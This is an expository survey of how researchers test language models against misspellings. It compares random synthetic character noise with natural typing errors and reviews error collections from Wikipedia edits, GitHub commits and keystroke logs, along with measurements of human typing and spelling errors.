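# Natural typing errors and synthetic character noise in tests of language models

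## Three kinds of character noise and how they are put into a test

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, translation services and many search tools, learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce words. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These questions seldom contain misspellings, but people who type to a model drop or double letters, hit the wrong key, or don't know how a word is spelled. To measure how well models handle such errors, researchers add character noise to a benchmark by changing, removing, adding or reordering letters, then see how far the score falls. Usually a program makes these changes at random, because real mistakes take far longer to collect. How much the resulting score reveals about performance for real users depends first of all on where the errors come from.

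### Errors by origin

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave the field its basic division. A natural error is a spelling or typing error that a person makes unintentionally. Synthetic noise is character changes that a program makes without using the model under test. An adversarial edit is a character change that someone chooses, usually with a search program, because it makes a particular model fail.

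Natural errors come from slips of the finger or gaps in knowledge. The term excludes spellings that people choose, such as "woooow" for emphasis or "cl0sed" to get past a filter, although the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) includes these among misspellings. Writers correct many of their mistakes before sending or saving a text, and those they leave uncorrected are called surviving errors. To see the corrected ones, a researcher needs a keystroke log, which records every key pressed, including deletions.

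A single misspelled word doesn't show how the error was made. A hurried typist may write "teh" by striking the "e" before the "h". A program that swaps two neighbouring letters of "the" can make only two swaps, one of which produces "teh". An adversarial search may try the same swap and keep it because it changes the model's answer. Sperduti and Moreo make the general point that any misspelling a program generates could plausibly also occur in real writing.

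The three kinds of noise differ in which words contain errors, which errors they contain, and how often. A program that draws replacement letters uniformly turns "the" into "tqe" as often as "tje", though "j" is next to "h" on the keyboard and "q" is not. Synthetic noise can also leave out errors that people make. Belinkov and Bisk's letter-swapping program skips words of fewer than four letters, so it never produces "teh".

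### Edit operations and simple generators

An edit operation is one insertion, deletion, substitution or transposition (a swap of two neighbouring characters). A keyboard-adjacent substitution replaces a letter with one on a neighbouring key.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The train leaves at seven. |
| Insertion | The traiin leaves at seven. |
| Deletion | The train leves at seven. |
| Transposition | The train laeves at seven. |
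| Substitution, any letter | The brain leaves at seven. |
| Substitution, neighbouring key | The traon leaves at seven. |

"Traon" is a non-word error, since no dictionary lists it. "Brain" is a real-word error because it is another valid word, so a spell checker that only looks words up will not flag it.

Edit distance is the smallest number of edit operations that turns one string into another. Every altered sentence in the table is at distance 1 from the original. Some definitions leave out transposition, so "laeves" then counts as two edits. Most simple generators make one edit per word, which keeps each word close to its correct spelling, but people sometimes depart much further from it. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) mentions French Reddit users who write "catho" for "catholique", which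 is five deletions away. This is an abbreviation rather than a typing error, but models can receive both in the same text.

Two generators are common in the literature. The uniform generator picks an operation and a position at random and ignores the keyboard layout. Karpukhin and colleagues used a version of it to make training data. Each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of the four operations, so "whale" could become "whle", "wxhale", "whalz" or "wahle". The keyboard-adjacent generator substitutes only characters from neighbouring keys. Belinkov and Bisk's version turns "noise" into "noide". More elaborate programs add rules about typing or probabilities estimated from recorded errors. None of these methods transfers directly to Chinese or Japanese, where people type with an input method editor (software that turns typed sounds or shapes into characters).

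Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, misspelled "committee" in several ways. A random letter swap gave "comimttee", a neighbouring key gave "comnittee", and a list of common misspellings gave "comittee". Their test set mixes all of these kinds of error under the single heading of typos. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software library for altering test questions, warns that "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. His catalogue therefore lists plain character-level typos separately from "realistic" ones, which include missed spaces, doubled keys and phonetic slips.

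Researchers also disagree about what their generators represent. *LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark of altered questions, changes characters in randomly selected words and presents this as a simulation of human typing errors. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses a more careful, keyboard-constrained generator but states that its output is not meant to represent naturally occurring writing. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) dismisses most earlier edits as largely theoretical and argues that its own, which are based on the QWERTY layout, measure the damage a deployed system actually receives. That claim needs evidence of how often people hit neighbouring keys by mistake, in which words, and whether they notice, because the layout shows only which keys are neighbours.

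### The standard corruption test

In the usual experiment, a researcher scores a model on a labelled benchmark, has a program corrupt the questions at a set rate, and scores the model again against the same answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this design in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They drew 1,000 examples from each of four benchmarks, altered one random character in each selected word, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds to average out chance variation.

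The noise rate is the share of words in a text that contain an error. Zhu and colleagues used rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%, and the average accuracy of their four open models fell from 74% on clean text to below 40% at the highest rate. Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard program altered one letter in every word. In short texts, the number of errors varies a lot even when the rate is fixed. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas gave each word of a search question a 20% chance of an error. A six-word question, about the average length in one of their two datasets, contains 1.2 errors on average, but roughly one in four such questions has none.

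The clean-noisy gap is the model's score on clean input minus its score on the same input with errors:

gap = clean score − noisy score

relative gap = (clean score − noisy score) ÷ clean score

Sperduti and Moreo give the plain difference as the measure most papers use. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, report the relative version so that they can compare models with different starting points. The two can disagree, as three of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested with keyboard noise at 10% show:

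| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard mode | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 points | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 13.7 points | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 11.2 points | 19.0% |

Qwen loses more points than Mistral but a smaller share of its original score. Neither figure corrects for guessing, although a model that understood nothing would still get about half of yes/no questions right. Translation tests usually use BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The drop in BLEU is calculated by the same subtraction.

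An accuracy gap is also a net figure, so it can be small even when individual answers change. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy barely changed, but around fifty answers changed on each model, some from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

These tests assume that the noise doesn't change the correct answer. If a typo turns 15 apples into 16, a model may reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, therefore leave digits and number words unchanged. They also add typos only to the test item and not to the instructions, whereas some benchmarks in Sperduti and Moreo's survey put misspellings in the prompt. Protecting the numbers makes the score easier to interpret but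 the noise slightly less realistic, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They tested models at corruption levels of up to 0.7, or seven typos for every ten words. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* treats that level as a stress test, because a reader may be unable to recover the information the task needs.

### Bringing real errors into the test

Researchers who want recorded human errors in place of random ones have three routes.

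The most direct way to test natural noise is to collect noisy text and annotate it. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) calls this the ideal but says it is rare, because trained annotators would have to correct the text and label it afresh for every task, language and subject area. The corrected text is needed to compute the gap between a model's scores on clean and noisy versions of each sentence. Real text is also mostly correct, so collectors have to search through a lot of it and keep the parts with errors, which gives the collection more errors than ordinary writing. Real text also contains other kinds of noise besides misspellings. Much of the difficulty of MTNT, a widely used set of Reddit comments with translations, lies in new names, borrowed words, loose grammar and emoticons, and Karpukhin and colleagues point out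 that its rate of spelling errors is not especially high.

A variant that takes less work starts from clean text. For *NoiseQA* (2021), a test of question answering, people retyped existing questions without being able to correct their mistakes. This produces natural errors paired with an exact clean copy and the original answers. It also keeps mistakes that the typists would normally have fixed, so the error rate may differ from that of text people could correct. Even so, the retyped questions had a word error rate of 7.42%, against 23.93% for the synthetic keyboard version of the same questions. Differences between the raw performance drops on the two versions therefore reflect the amount of noise as much as the kind.

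Altıntaş and colleagues asked native speakers of five languages to write altered versions of test questions by hand. The speakers knew which mistakes were plausible in their language, but they made them on purpose, so the errors are imitations of natural ones.

The second method uses an error dictionary, which lists correct words with misspellings that people have produced. A program finds listed words in a clean text and replaces them with recorded misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk built such dictionaries for French, German and Czech from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing. Their program replaced every word that had an entry and chose among multiple misspellings with equal probability, so a misspelling recorded once could appear as often as a common one. The dictionaries covered 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. For words longer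 than four letters, coverage fell to 25% in German and 32% in Czech, so short words were more likely to be changed. Coverage also limits the noise rate. When Karpukhin and colleagues set their program to corrupt every German word it could, it changed 39% of the words in the text.

The third route is to sample from a noise model, a program that generates errors with probabilities set by rules or estimated from data. Náplava and colleagues estimated theirs from collections of writing in which annotators had marked every correction. They built a separate profile for each group of writers, with its own frequencies for errors in accents, capitals, spelling, punctuation and so on. The program first draws an error level for each sentence and then applies the error types, so some sentences contain many more errors than others, as in real writing. In the source collections, annotators had corrected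 4.7% of words and punctuation marks in essays by native English students and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. A researcher can scale a profile to any error level, and Náplava and colleagues criticize earlier studies for mostly setting this level arbitrarily.

Dictionary insertion and noise models are partly artificial, because a program selects which words to corrupt and how many. Sperduti and Moreo call dictionary-based errors "hybrid" because a person wrote each misspelling in another text and a program inserted it into the test. The "natural noise" in later studies is often of this kind.

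### Why a misspelling disturbs a model

Most language models read text as tokens rather than letters. A component called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary learned from a large body of text. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones are split into pieces. A misspelling can turn a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. Sometimes this does little harm. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas show "robustnessd" splitting into "robust", "ness" and "d", which keeps the original pieces intact. A changed letter in the middle of a word can leave the model with much less information about the intended word.

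Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this splitting from that of a longer prompt. On 500 school mathematics problems, one model scored 69.4% with clean text, 66.2% when they padded the prompt with harmless words, and 64.2% with keyboard noise that produced the same number of tokens as the padding. But the model scored 68.2% with letter swaps, which split words just as much. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better when no word in the input is split, but words that split are also rarer and may be harder anyway.

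Some of the damage from character noise evidently comes from the lost letters themselves, not just from changes in how words are split into tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) kept every letter in place and changed only where the tokens began and ended. Models still performed fairly well, though not perfectly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers. One read raw bytes, so it had no familiar word-pieces to lose, but its relative gap on noisy English was still 14%, against an average of 15% for all fourteen.

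Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to give it its own token than one trained on edited prose. A model may therefore have partly learned to handle frequent human errors, while a random edit often produces a string that was rare in its training data, so synthetic noise may exaggerate the harm from typing errors. It may also understate the harm, because simple generators seldom produce real-word errors or misspellings several edits from the correct form.

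### What the evidence has to settle

The most obvious question is whether synthetic noise hurts a model's performance as much as natural errors do at the same noise rate. If it hurts more, a test on random typos overestimates the effect of real users' errors, and if it hurts less, the test underestimates it.

Someone choosing between two models may care only about which one holds up better, not by how much. For that person, it matters whether synthetic noise ranks models in the same order as natural errors do. Rankings are not generally stable under small changes. *Brittlebench* (2026), which alters benchmark questions in many ways besides typos, found substantial effects on rankings, and Tran cites its figure that a single kind of alteration reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases.

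Finally, developers want to know whether training on synthetic noise helps a model handle real errors. Belinkov and Bisk found that it did not, but Karpukhin and colleagues, whose training noise also included random deletions and insertions, found that it helped.

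## Collections of real errors from edit histories and keystroke logs

To put real errors into a test, a researcher needs both the word a person typed and the word that person meant. Published text usually supplies only the typed word. *Analysis of English Spelling Errors in a Word-Typing Game* (2016) describes this problem with errors gathered from Twitter, where a program can match an odd-looking word to a similar known one but can't be sure that the writer meant it. The larger collections therefore use records that contain both the mistake and its correction. Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub keep old versions of their texts, so a program can find an error and its later fix. Keystroke logs also record the corrections writers make as they type.

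### Wikipedia revisions

Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so a program can compare consecutive versions to find the words an editor replaced. *Mining Wikipedia’s Article Revision History for Training Computational Linguistics Algorithms* (Nelken and Yamangil, 2008) used such comparisons to collect errors and their corrections. Spelling corrections are hard to isolate because editors also update facts, rephrase sentences and sometimes vandalize the page.

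In *Mining Naturally-occurring Corrections and Paraphrases from Wikipedia's Revision History*, Max and Wisniewski (2010) describe WiCoPaCo, a collection of edits from the French Wikipedia. They kept replacements of up to seven words and left out changes by automated accounts, changes to punctuation or capitals alone, and sentences that had changed too much. This gave them 408,816 changes, each stored with its whole paragraph.

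To find the spelling errors among these, Max and Wisniewski ran a spell checker on the old and new word in each one-word change. If only the old word failed, they counted a non-word error. If both passed, the change was either a real-word error or a rewording. They dropped cases where the new word failed, which were mostly names, foreign words and spam. They also discarded non-word pairs more than five edits apart and real-word pairs more than three apart, because larger changes in a sample were mostly rewordings or spam. That left 72,493 non-word and 74,100 real-word errors.

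Small rewordings can still be mistaken for corrections, since a change from singular to plural looks just like the correction of a real-word error. The method also assumes that the later version is correct. To check this, Max and Wisniewski suggest keeping a change from A to B only if it is much more frequent than the change from B to A.

Even a collection this large misses many errors. Max and Wisniewski compiled a list of misspellings and corrections from 80% of their data and tested it on the other 20%. The list contained the right correction for 58.7% of the non-word errors. An error dictionary built the same way would reproduce recurring mistakes but omit many of the rarer ones.

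WikiTypo is a newer collection in six languages. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built it partly because company policies had limited access to earlier data. Their program inspected 320,000 pages, listed the words that editors had removed and added, and kept a pair of words if it met three conditions:

- The two words were exactly one edit apart.
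- Neither contained special characters.
- Both had at least two characters.

This produced 15,000 pairs for German, 14,900 for French, 9,370 for English, 8,200 for Spanish, 4,060 for Turkish and 3,300 for Hindi. Other researchers have mined Japanese Wikipedia in a similar way.

The distance-one rule takes little computation and needs no dictionary, so it is easy to apply to a new language. But it removes many genuine errors. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used Levenshtein distance, which in its standard form counts a swap of adjacent letters as two edits, so the rule excludes misspellings such as "teh" and "recieve".

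The rule also lets in pairs that may not be errors, because none of the three conditions tests whether the old word was wrong. One published example replaces German "hören" (to hear) with "hörten" (heard), which turns the test sentence into roughly "I want to heard the album". Somebody may have made that mistake, but an editor changing the tense of a sentence would produce the same pair. The French example, "veut" for "veux", is a more believable mistake, since the two forms sound alike. WikiTypo is a dictionary of word pairs, without the surrounding paragraphs that WiCoPaCo keeps, so it gives users little evidence for judging a doubtful pair.

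Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues then inserted the misspellings into standard test sets at random. They aimed to change up to a fifth of the words in each text, with a maximum of four, and the actual noise rate ranged from 9% for Hindi to 15% for Turkish. The kinds of words affected also varied by language. In the largest test set, the English version had 4,475 misspelled verbs, while the German, Spanish and French versions each had between 2,227 and 2,537. Comparisons between languages on this data therefore partly reflect how much noise each language received and which kinds of words it affected.

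Misspelled names are rare in WikiTypo, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used a keyboard-error generator for the test in which models had to find the names of people, places and organizations. One of the three tasks in their study of real-world noise therefore used synthetic noise.

### Commits that mention a typo

Programmers on GitHub save changes in batches called commits, each with a short message, often something like "fix typo". Hagiwara and Mita (2020), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, used these messages to find corrections. They expected cleaner data than Wikipedia's because the person making a change has usually stated its purpose and, in many projects, a colleague has reviewed it.

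They collected the data in four steps:

1. They selected 43,462 projects with recent activity, at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), a moderate size and a licence that allowed reuse.
2. They took every commit whose message contained "typo" and paired each deleted line with the line that replaced it. They skipped commits with more than ten such pairs, which were unlikely to be simple corrections. This gave 685,377 pairs, which they call edits.
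3. They ran a language detector that recognizes programming languages as well as human ones. They dropped an edit if either line was code or if the two lines were in different languages, which left 353,055.
4. They trained a classifier to separate typo corrections from changes of meaning in English, Chinese and Japanese.

For the last step, fluent speakers labelled 200 edits in each language. The classifier used only three features. One was whether the edit changed nothing but numbers, because all such edits in the sample had turned out to be changes of meaning. The others were two ratios:

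fluency ratio = perplexity of the new line ÷ perplexity of the old line

normalized distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer line

Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability, so a correction should usually lower it. The normalized edit distance is small when little has changed. In one of Hagiwara and Mita's examples, a programmer corrected "trys" to "tries" in a comment about 60 characters long. That takes two edits, so the distance is about 2/60, or 0.03.

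The classifier reached an F1 of 0.92 for English, 0.90 for Chinese and 0.93 for Japanese. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged edits that are typos with the share of typos that the classifier finds. About two thirds of the labelled edits were typos, so labelling every edit a typo would already give an F1 of about 0.8, which makes these results a little less impressive.

Hagiwara and Mita added the classifier's labels to the data but did not delete any edits. About a quarter of the 339,430 English edits are labeled as changes of meaning, and a researcher who ignores the labels will treat those as errors too. The Chinese and Japanese edits are labeled the same way, but edits in other languages are not labeled.

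The word "typo" is also broader here than in most robustness tests. It includes errors in punctuation, capitals and grammar, and only 39% of the corrections in the labelled English sample were to spelling. English accounts for 96% of the edits, partly because the search term was an English word. Even in the Chinese and Japanese text, many of the frequent corrections are to English words.

Two common spell checkers did poorly on the labelled English spelling errors, scoring 0.58 and 0.52 on a measure similar to F1. Hagiwara and Mita take this as a sign that the corpus contains difficult errors. They may be right, though the result rests on only 56 edits. The low scores may also reflect how errors get into the corpus, since a mistake never reaches the edit history if a programmer's own spell checker underlines it and the programmer fixes it before saving.

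### Keystroke logs

Keystroke logs record the mistakes that writers correct as they type. For *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, Baba and Suzuki (2012) logged the keystrokes of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as they described a photograph or made up what the person or animal in it was saying. The workers did not know that the researchers were studying their typing. Baba and Suzuki disabled the mouse and arrow keys in the text box, so workers could correct themselves only with the backspace key.

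When a participant corrects an error before finishing the word, the program has to infer the rest of the misspelling. Suppose a participant types "misssp", presses backspace twice and then types "pell". Removing the two deleted letters gives the intended word, "misspell". To find the full misspelling, the program compares "misssp" with the possible beginnings of the intended word ("miss", "missp", "misspe" and so on). The closest is "missp", one edit away, so the program treats "misssp" as a mistake for "missp". It then adds the remaining letters, "ell", and records "missspell" as the error.

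Baba and Suzuki kept pairs of typed and corrected words that were no more than two edits apart, which gave them 44,104 pairs in English and 4,808 in Japanese. The writers had made the corrections themselves, so nobody had to guess what they meant. But people also backspace to replace a correctly spelled word. Someone who types "there" and then decides on "these" leaves a pair that passes the same filter.

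The largest logs come from typing tests. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,960 visitors to a typing-test website as they each copied 15 short English sentences on a computer (*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, 2018). Palin, Feit and colleagues did the same with 37,370 people on their own phones (*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, 2019). In a copying task the researcher knows the intended text, so an error the typist never noticed is as easy to find as one the typist corrected.

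Participants have the correct spelling in front of them, so someone who can't spell "accommodate" can still copy it. As a result, these logs show many slips of the finger and few errors of spelling knowledge. That suited Dhakal and colleagues, who wanted to study hand movements separately from composing and editing text. It is a drawback for researchers who want to imitate chatbot users, because the logs leave out many of the errors those users make.

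The participants were not typical either. In the desktop study, 68% came from the United States, three quarters were between 11 and 30 years old, and 72% had taken a typing course. About 193,000 of the 406,000 people who started the desktop test finished it, and on phones only 19% did. Both studies excluded people whose text still contained more than 25% errors, so the least accurate typists are missing. Palin and colleagues checked for bias with a smaller sample of 1,475 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and type of phone. These people left errors in 2.25% of characters, compared with 2.34% in the full sample. This suggests that demographics did not bias the error rate much, but everybody in the smaller sample had also chosen to take a typing test.

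Typing errors are harder to identify on phones because software changes the text while people type. Palin and colleagues could not always see which key a person had pressed, so they worked from changes in the text box. If several characters changed at once and the length stayed about the same, they counted the change as an autocorrection. They tested this rule on 15 people whose screens they had filmed. It detected 32 of the 34 real autocorrections but also flagged 11 other events, so individual labels in the data are not fully reliable.

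*ITE typing dataset* (Leino, 2024) contains logs from 46,755 people typing in English and 8,661 typing in Finnish on their own phones, with autocorrections and accepted suggestions marked at the level of single keystrokes. Aalto University collected the data in 2019 and 2020. *A Dataset of Noisy Typing on QWERTY Keyboards* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2023) combines thousands of sentences from earlier experiments, whose input methods ranged from desktop keyboards to smartwatches and mid-air typing.

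### Logs of people writing their own text

Errors that come from not knowing a spelling show up when people choose their own words. For *Logging Keystrokes in Writing by English Learners*, Velentzas, Caines and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to copy a 300-word passage and then write an essay. Their collection, KUPA-KEYS, covers 1,006 people, about a fifth of them native speakers of English. Researchers can use it to compare the slips each person makes when copying with the errors they make when composing.

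*The KLiCKe Corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) contains keystroke logs of about 5,000 argumentative essays by adults in the United States. Smaller collections exist in other languages. *The Pro-TEXT Corpus* contains French texts by several groups of writers, including children and people with dyslexia, and the *GENIUS Keylog Corpus* (2026) has 259 essays by German high school students.

Most of these collections were made to study how people plan, pause and revise, and some of the logs can't be used to study spelling errors. Velentzas and colleagues mention a set of essay logs from 5,000 writers, released for an online competition in 2023, in which the organizers had anonymized all letters and digits. KUPA-KEYS keeps the letters, and assessors graded its essays for proficiency, but anyone who wants the errors left in the final text still has to find them and decide what each writer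 meant.

School and exam essays are also very different from messages typed in a hurry. Of the datasets Velentzas and colleagues list, the closest to everyday typing is Clarkson II, a 2017 collection of keystrokes from 103 people using their own computers normally over two and a half years. It contains 12.6 million keystrokes, less than a tenth of the number in Dhakal and colleagues' typing test.

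Hagiwara and Mita looked at three collections of essays by language learners that annotators had corrected, and found that only 9 to 13% of the errors were in spelling. The rest were problems such as wrong verb forms or missing articles, so a test that uses whole learner sentences mostly measures how a model handles unusual grammar. Researchers can avoid this by taking only the misspelled words, but these are still the mistakes of people writing in a second language.

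### Which errors survive

People who type to a chatbot also correct themselves before they press Enter. A realistic test needs the errors that remain, and neither keystroke corrections nor edit histories provide a fair sample of those. For any type of error:

errors in a sent message = errors made × share the writer leaves in

errors in an edit history = errors made × share the writer leaves in × share someone later fixes

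Edit histories record only the errors that someone corrected, so they can misrepresent how common each kind of error is. Suppose a text is published with 30 missing letters and 10 wrong ones, a ratio of three to one, and editors later fix half of the missing letters but 80% of the wrong ones. The edit history then contains 15 missing letters and 8 wrong ones, a ratio of less than two to one. It also omits errors that nobody noticed, which a language model given the original text would still receive.

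Writers correct many of their errors as they type. In the desktop typing test, 6.3% of key presses were backspaces or deletes, but errors remained in only 1.17% of the characters. One mistake can take several backspaces to fix, so the first figure is not an error rate. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), a study that reconstructs typed sentences from brain recordings, gives a more direct measure of uncorrected typing. Its participants could not correct anything, and 3.9% of their keystrokes were wrong, with at least one error in 65% of the sentences. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how many errors correction removes.

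Palin and colleagues found that phone users pressed backspace less often than desktop users (1.89 times per sentence, against 2.29) and left errors in their text at twice the rate. They suggest that mistakes take more effort to fix on a phone. The share of errors left uncorrected therefore depends on the device, and presumably also on how much the writer cares about the result, since someone editing an encyclopedia has more reason to reread a sentence than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

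Correction also changes which kinds of errors remain. Baba and Suzuki compared the mistakes their participants had fixed with 10,608 common misspellings from Wikipedia and a spelling website. Wrong letters were the most common error among the fixed mistakes, while missing letters were the most common in the lists. The listed misspellings were also more likely to have an error in the middle of a word, a doubled letter typed only once ("tomorow"), or a wrong vowel ("visable"). Baba and Suzuki conclude that people more easily notice wrong consonants and mistakes at the start or end of a word.

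This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, but the two sets of errors came from different people. Lists of common misspellings exist because many writers believe those spellings are right, and a writer who thinks "visable" is correct won't change it when rereading. The lists also count each misspelling once, no matter how often people make it. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from comparing typing slips with gaps in spelling knowledge, rather than from what people notice.

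The copying logs could settle part of this, since they show both the corrected and the surviving errors of the same typists, but only for typing slips. For spelling knowledge, someone would have to go through logs of people composing text and mark the errors that remain. Until then, a researcher who inserts "natural" errors into a benchmark has to choose between collections that are each missing something:

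| Collection | Source | Size | Languages | Main filter | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCoPaCo, by Max and Wisniewski | Wikipedia edits | 146,593 spelling errors | French | One-word changes of up to 5 edits (non-word) or 3 edits (real-word) | Errors nobody fixed; some rewordings count as errors |
| WikiTypo, by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues | Wikipedia edits | About 54,800 word pairs | English, French, German, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish | Exactly one edit apart | Swapped letters, longer errors and most names; some changes of tense or meaning count as errors |
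| GitHub Typo Corpus, by Hagiwara and Mita | Software projects | 353,055 edits | More than 15, but 96% English | "Typo" in the commit message; no program code | Everyday writing; errors fixed before saving |
| Keystroke pairs, by Baba and Suzuki | Descriptions of photographs | 48,912 word pairs | English, Japanese | Backspace used; at most two edits apart | Errors the writer left in |
| Desktop typing test, by Dhakal and colleagues | Copied sentences | 168,960 people | English | All 15 sentences finished; no more than 25% errors | Errors of spelling knowledge; very inaccurate typists |
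| Phone typing test, by Palin and colleagues | Copied sentences | 37,370 people | English | As for desktop, plus age limits | As for desktop; exact keys on some phones |
| KUPA-KEYS, by Velentzas and colleagues | Copied text and essays | 1,006 people | English | Computers only; essays on topic and long enough | Phone typing; short, hurried messages |
| KLiCKe, by Tian and colleagues | Timed essays | About 5,000 essays | English | Adults in the United States, on computers | Phone typing; short, hurried messages |

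## Measurements of how people mistype and misspell

Human typing and spelling errors are far from uniform, whereas a uniform generator gives every operation, position and replacement letter the same chance. The pattern of human errors depends on what people are writing and on which of their mistakes they notice. Researchers have measured these errors since the 1960s, at first to build spelling correctors and later to study typing itself.

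### One edit or several

In *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964), Damerau described a program that looked for a dictionary match to each unknown word, on the assumption that the word was at most one edit operation away from the correct spelling. Kukich reports in *Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (1992) that about 80% of the misspelled words in Damerau's data met that condition.

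Her survey also covers later counts from different kinds of writing. Pollock and Zamora took more than 50,000 non-word errors from scientific databases containing 25 million words. Mitton used 925 handwritten essays by high school students. Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop assembled 1,377 errors from several sources, including three adults who considered themselves very bad spellers. Kukich herself studied conversations that deaf people typed on text telephones.

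| Writing | Errors of a single edit | Errors in the first letter | Errors in short words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific databases (Pollock and Zamora) | 94% | 3.3% | 9.2% (3–4 letters) |
| Handwritten school essays (Mitton) | 69% | 7% | – |
| Mixed sources (Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop) | – | 1.4% | about 1.5% |
| Text-telephone conversations (Kukich) | – | 15% | over 63% (2–4 letters) |

A generator that makes one edit per misspelled word is nearly right for the scientific text, but it can't reproduce almost a third of the errors in the school essays. The students probably made more errors because they didn't know how to spell the words, and such errors tend to change more letters. *Spellcheckers*, an account of how such programs work, similarly reports that the great majority of mistyped words contain one single-letter error, but that single-letter correction is less useful for words the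 writer can't spell.

Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, studied 26,412 misspellings in 3,000 exam essays that native and non-native speakers had typed without a spell checker. The distance between a misspelling and the intended word depended on the writer's proficiency, measured by the essay's score, and not on whether English was the writer's first language.

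WikiTypo and the keystroke pairs of Baba and Suzuki can't add to these counts, because the researchers who made them filtered by edit distance.

Most generators also work one word at a time, so they never change the spacing between words. In the text-telephone conversations, 13% of non-word errors were words run together ("ofthe") and another 2% were words split in two ("sp ent"). In the exam essays, 7% of the misspellings spanned more than one typed word, as in "mor efun", not counting words run together.

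The text-telephone conversations are the most like chatbot messages of all this material. About 6% of their words had non-word errors, compared with 0.2% in the scientific databases and 0.05% in news agency copy. Flor and colleagues found errors of all kinds in 2.7% of words, though they had deliberately sampled about as many weak and strong essays as average ones. Synthetic tests often corrupt 10% or 20% of words.

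### Position and word length

If errors fell evenly across a word, one in eight errors in an eight-letter word would affect the first letter. In Pollock and Zamora's data, only 3.3% of all errors did, while 23% affected the third letter. The first-letter share was higher in the text-telephone conversations, at 15%, but most of those errors were in words of two to four letters, where a uniform generator would hit the first letter at least a quarter of the time.

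People often seem to mistype first letters and then fix them. Among the errors that participants corrected while typing in Baba and Suzuki's keystroke logs, letters were most often missing at the start of the word, and extra or wrong letters were common at both ends, whereas common misspellings tend to have their errors in the middle. Baba and Suzuki connect this with the "bathtub effect", the finding that people remember the beginnings and ends of English words best. So the rule that first letters are rarely wrong holds for text that someone has already checked, if only by glancing at the screen, but not for raw typing.

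Longer words give a typist more chances to slip. If each letter has the same probability *p* of going wrong, then for a word of *n* letters:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is 1%, a three-letter word has a 3.0% chance of an error and a ten-letter word has a 9.6% chance. A generator that picks words at random gives both words the same chance. Zhao and colleagues use a compromise between the two, picking words in proportion to the square root of their length, so the ten-letter word is 1.8 times as likely as the three-letter word to get an error.

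They cite Kukich for the claim that longer words attract more typos, but she describes the evidence on length as thin. The shares of errors she collected for short words range from 1.5% to over 63%. Those shares also depend on how many short words each text contained, and conversation contains many. Flor and colleagues provide better evidence from the exam essays, where a word's length and how common it is in English both strongly affected misspelling. Both effects varied with the writer's proficiency, and the effect of word frequency also differed between native and non-native speakers.

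### The mix of operations on keyboards and phones

The large typing tests on desktop computers and phones show which operations produce slips of the finger. The detailed error analysis in the desktop test covers 783 of its participants. The software used has no category for transpositions, so it counts any swapped letters as other types of error. The table converts the error rates into shares.

| Typists | Wrong letter | Missing letter | Extra letter |
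|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, all | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| Desktop, fastest tenth | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Desktop, slowest tenth | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Phone, surviving errors only | 56% | 33% | 11% |

A generator that chose uniformly among insertions, deletions and substitutions would put a third of its errors in each column. People make substitutions far more often than that, slow typists most of all. An older study by Grudin, which Kukich summarizes, found a similar difference between novices and experts. Six expert and eight novice typists copied magazine articles. Most of the novices' errors were substitutions, while most of the experts' were insertions, which happened when a finger struck two neighbouring keys at once.

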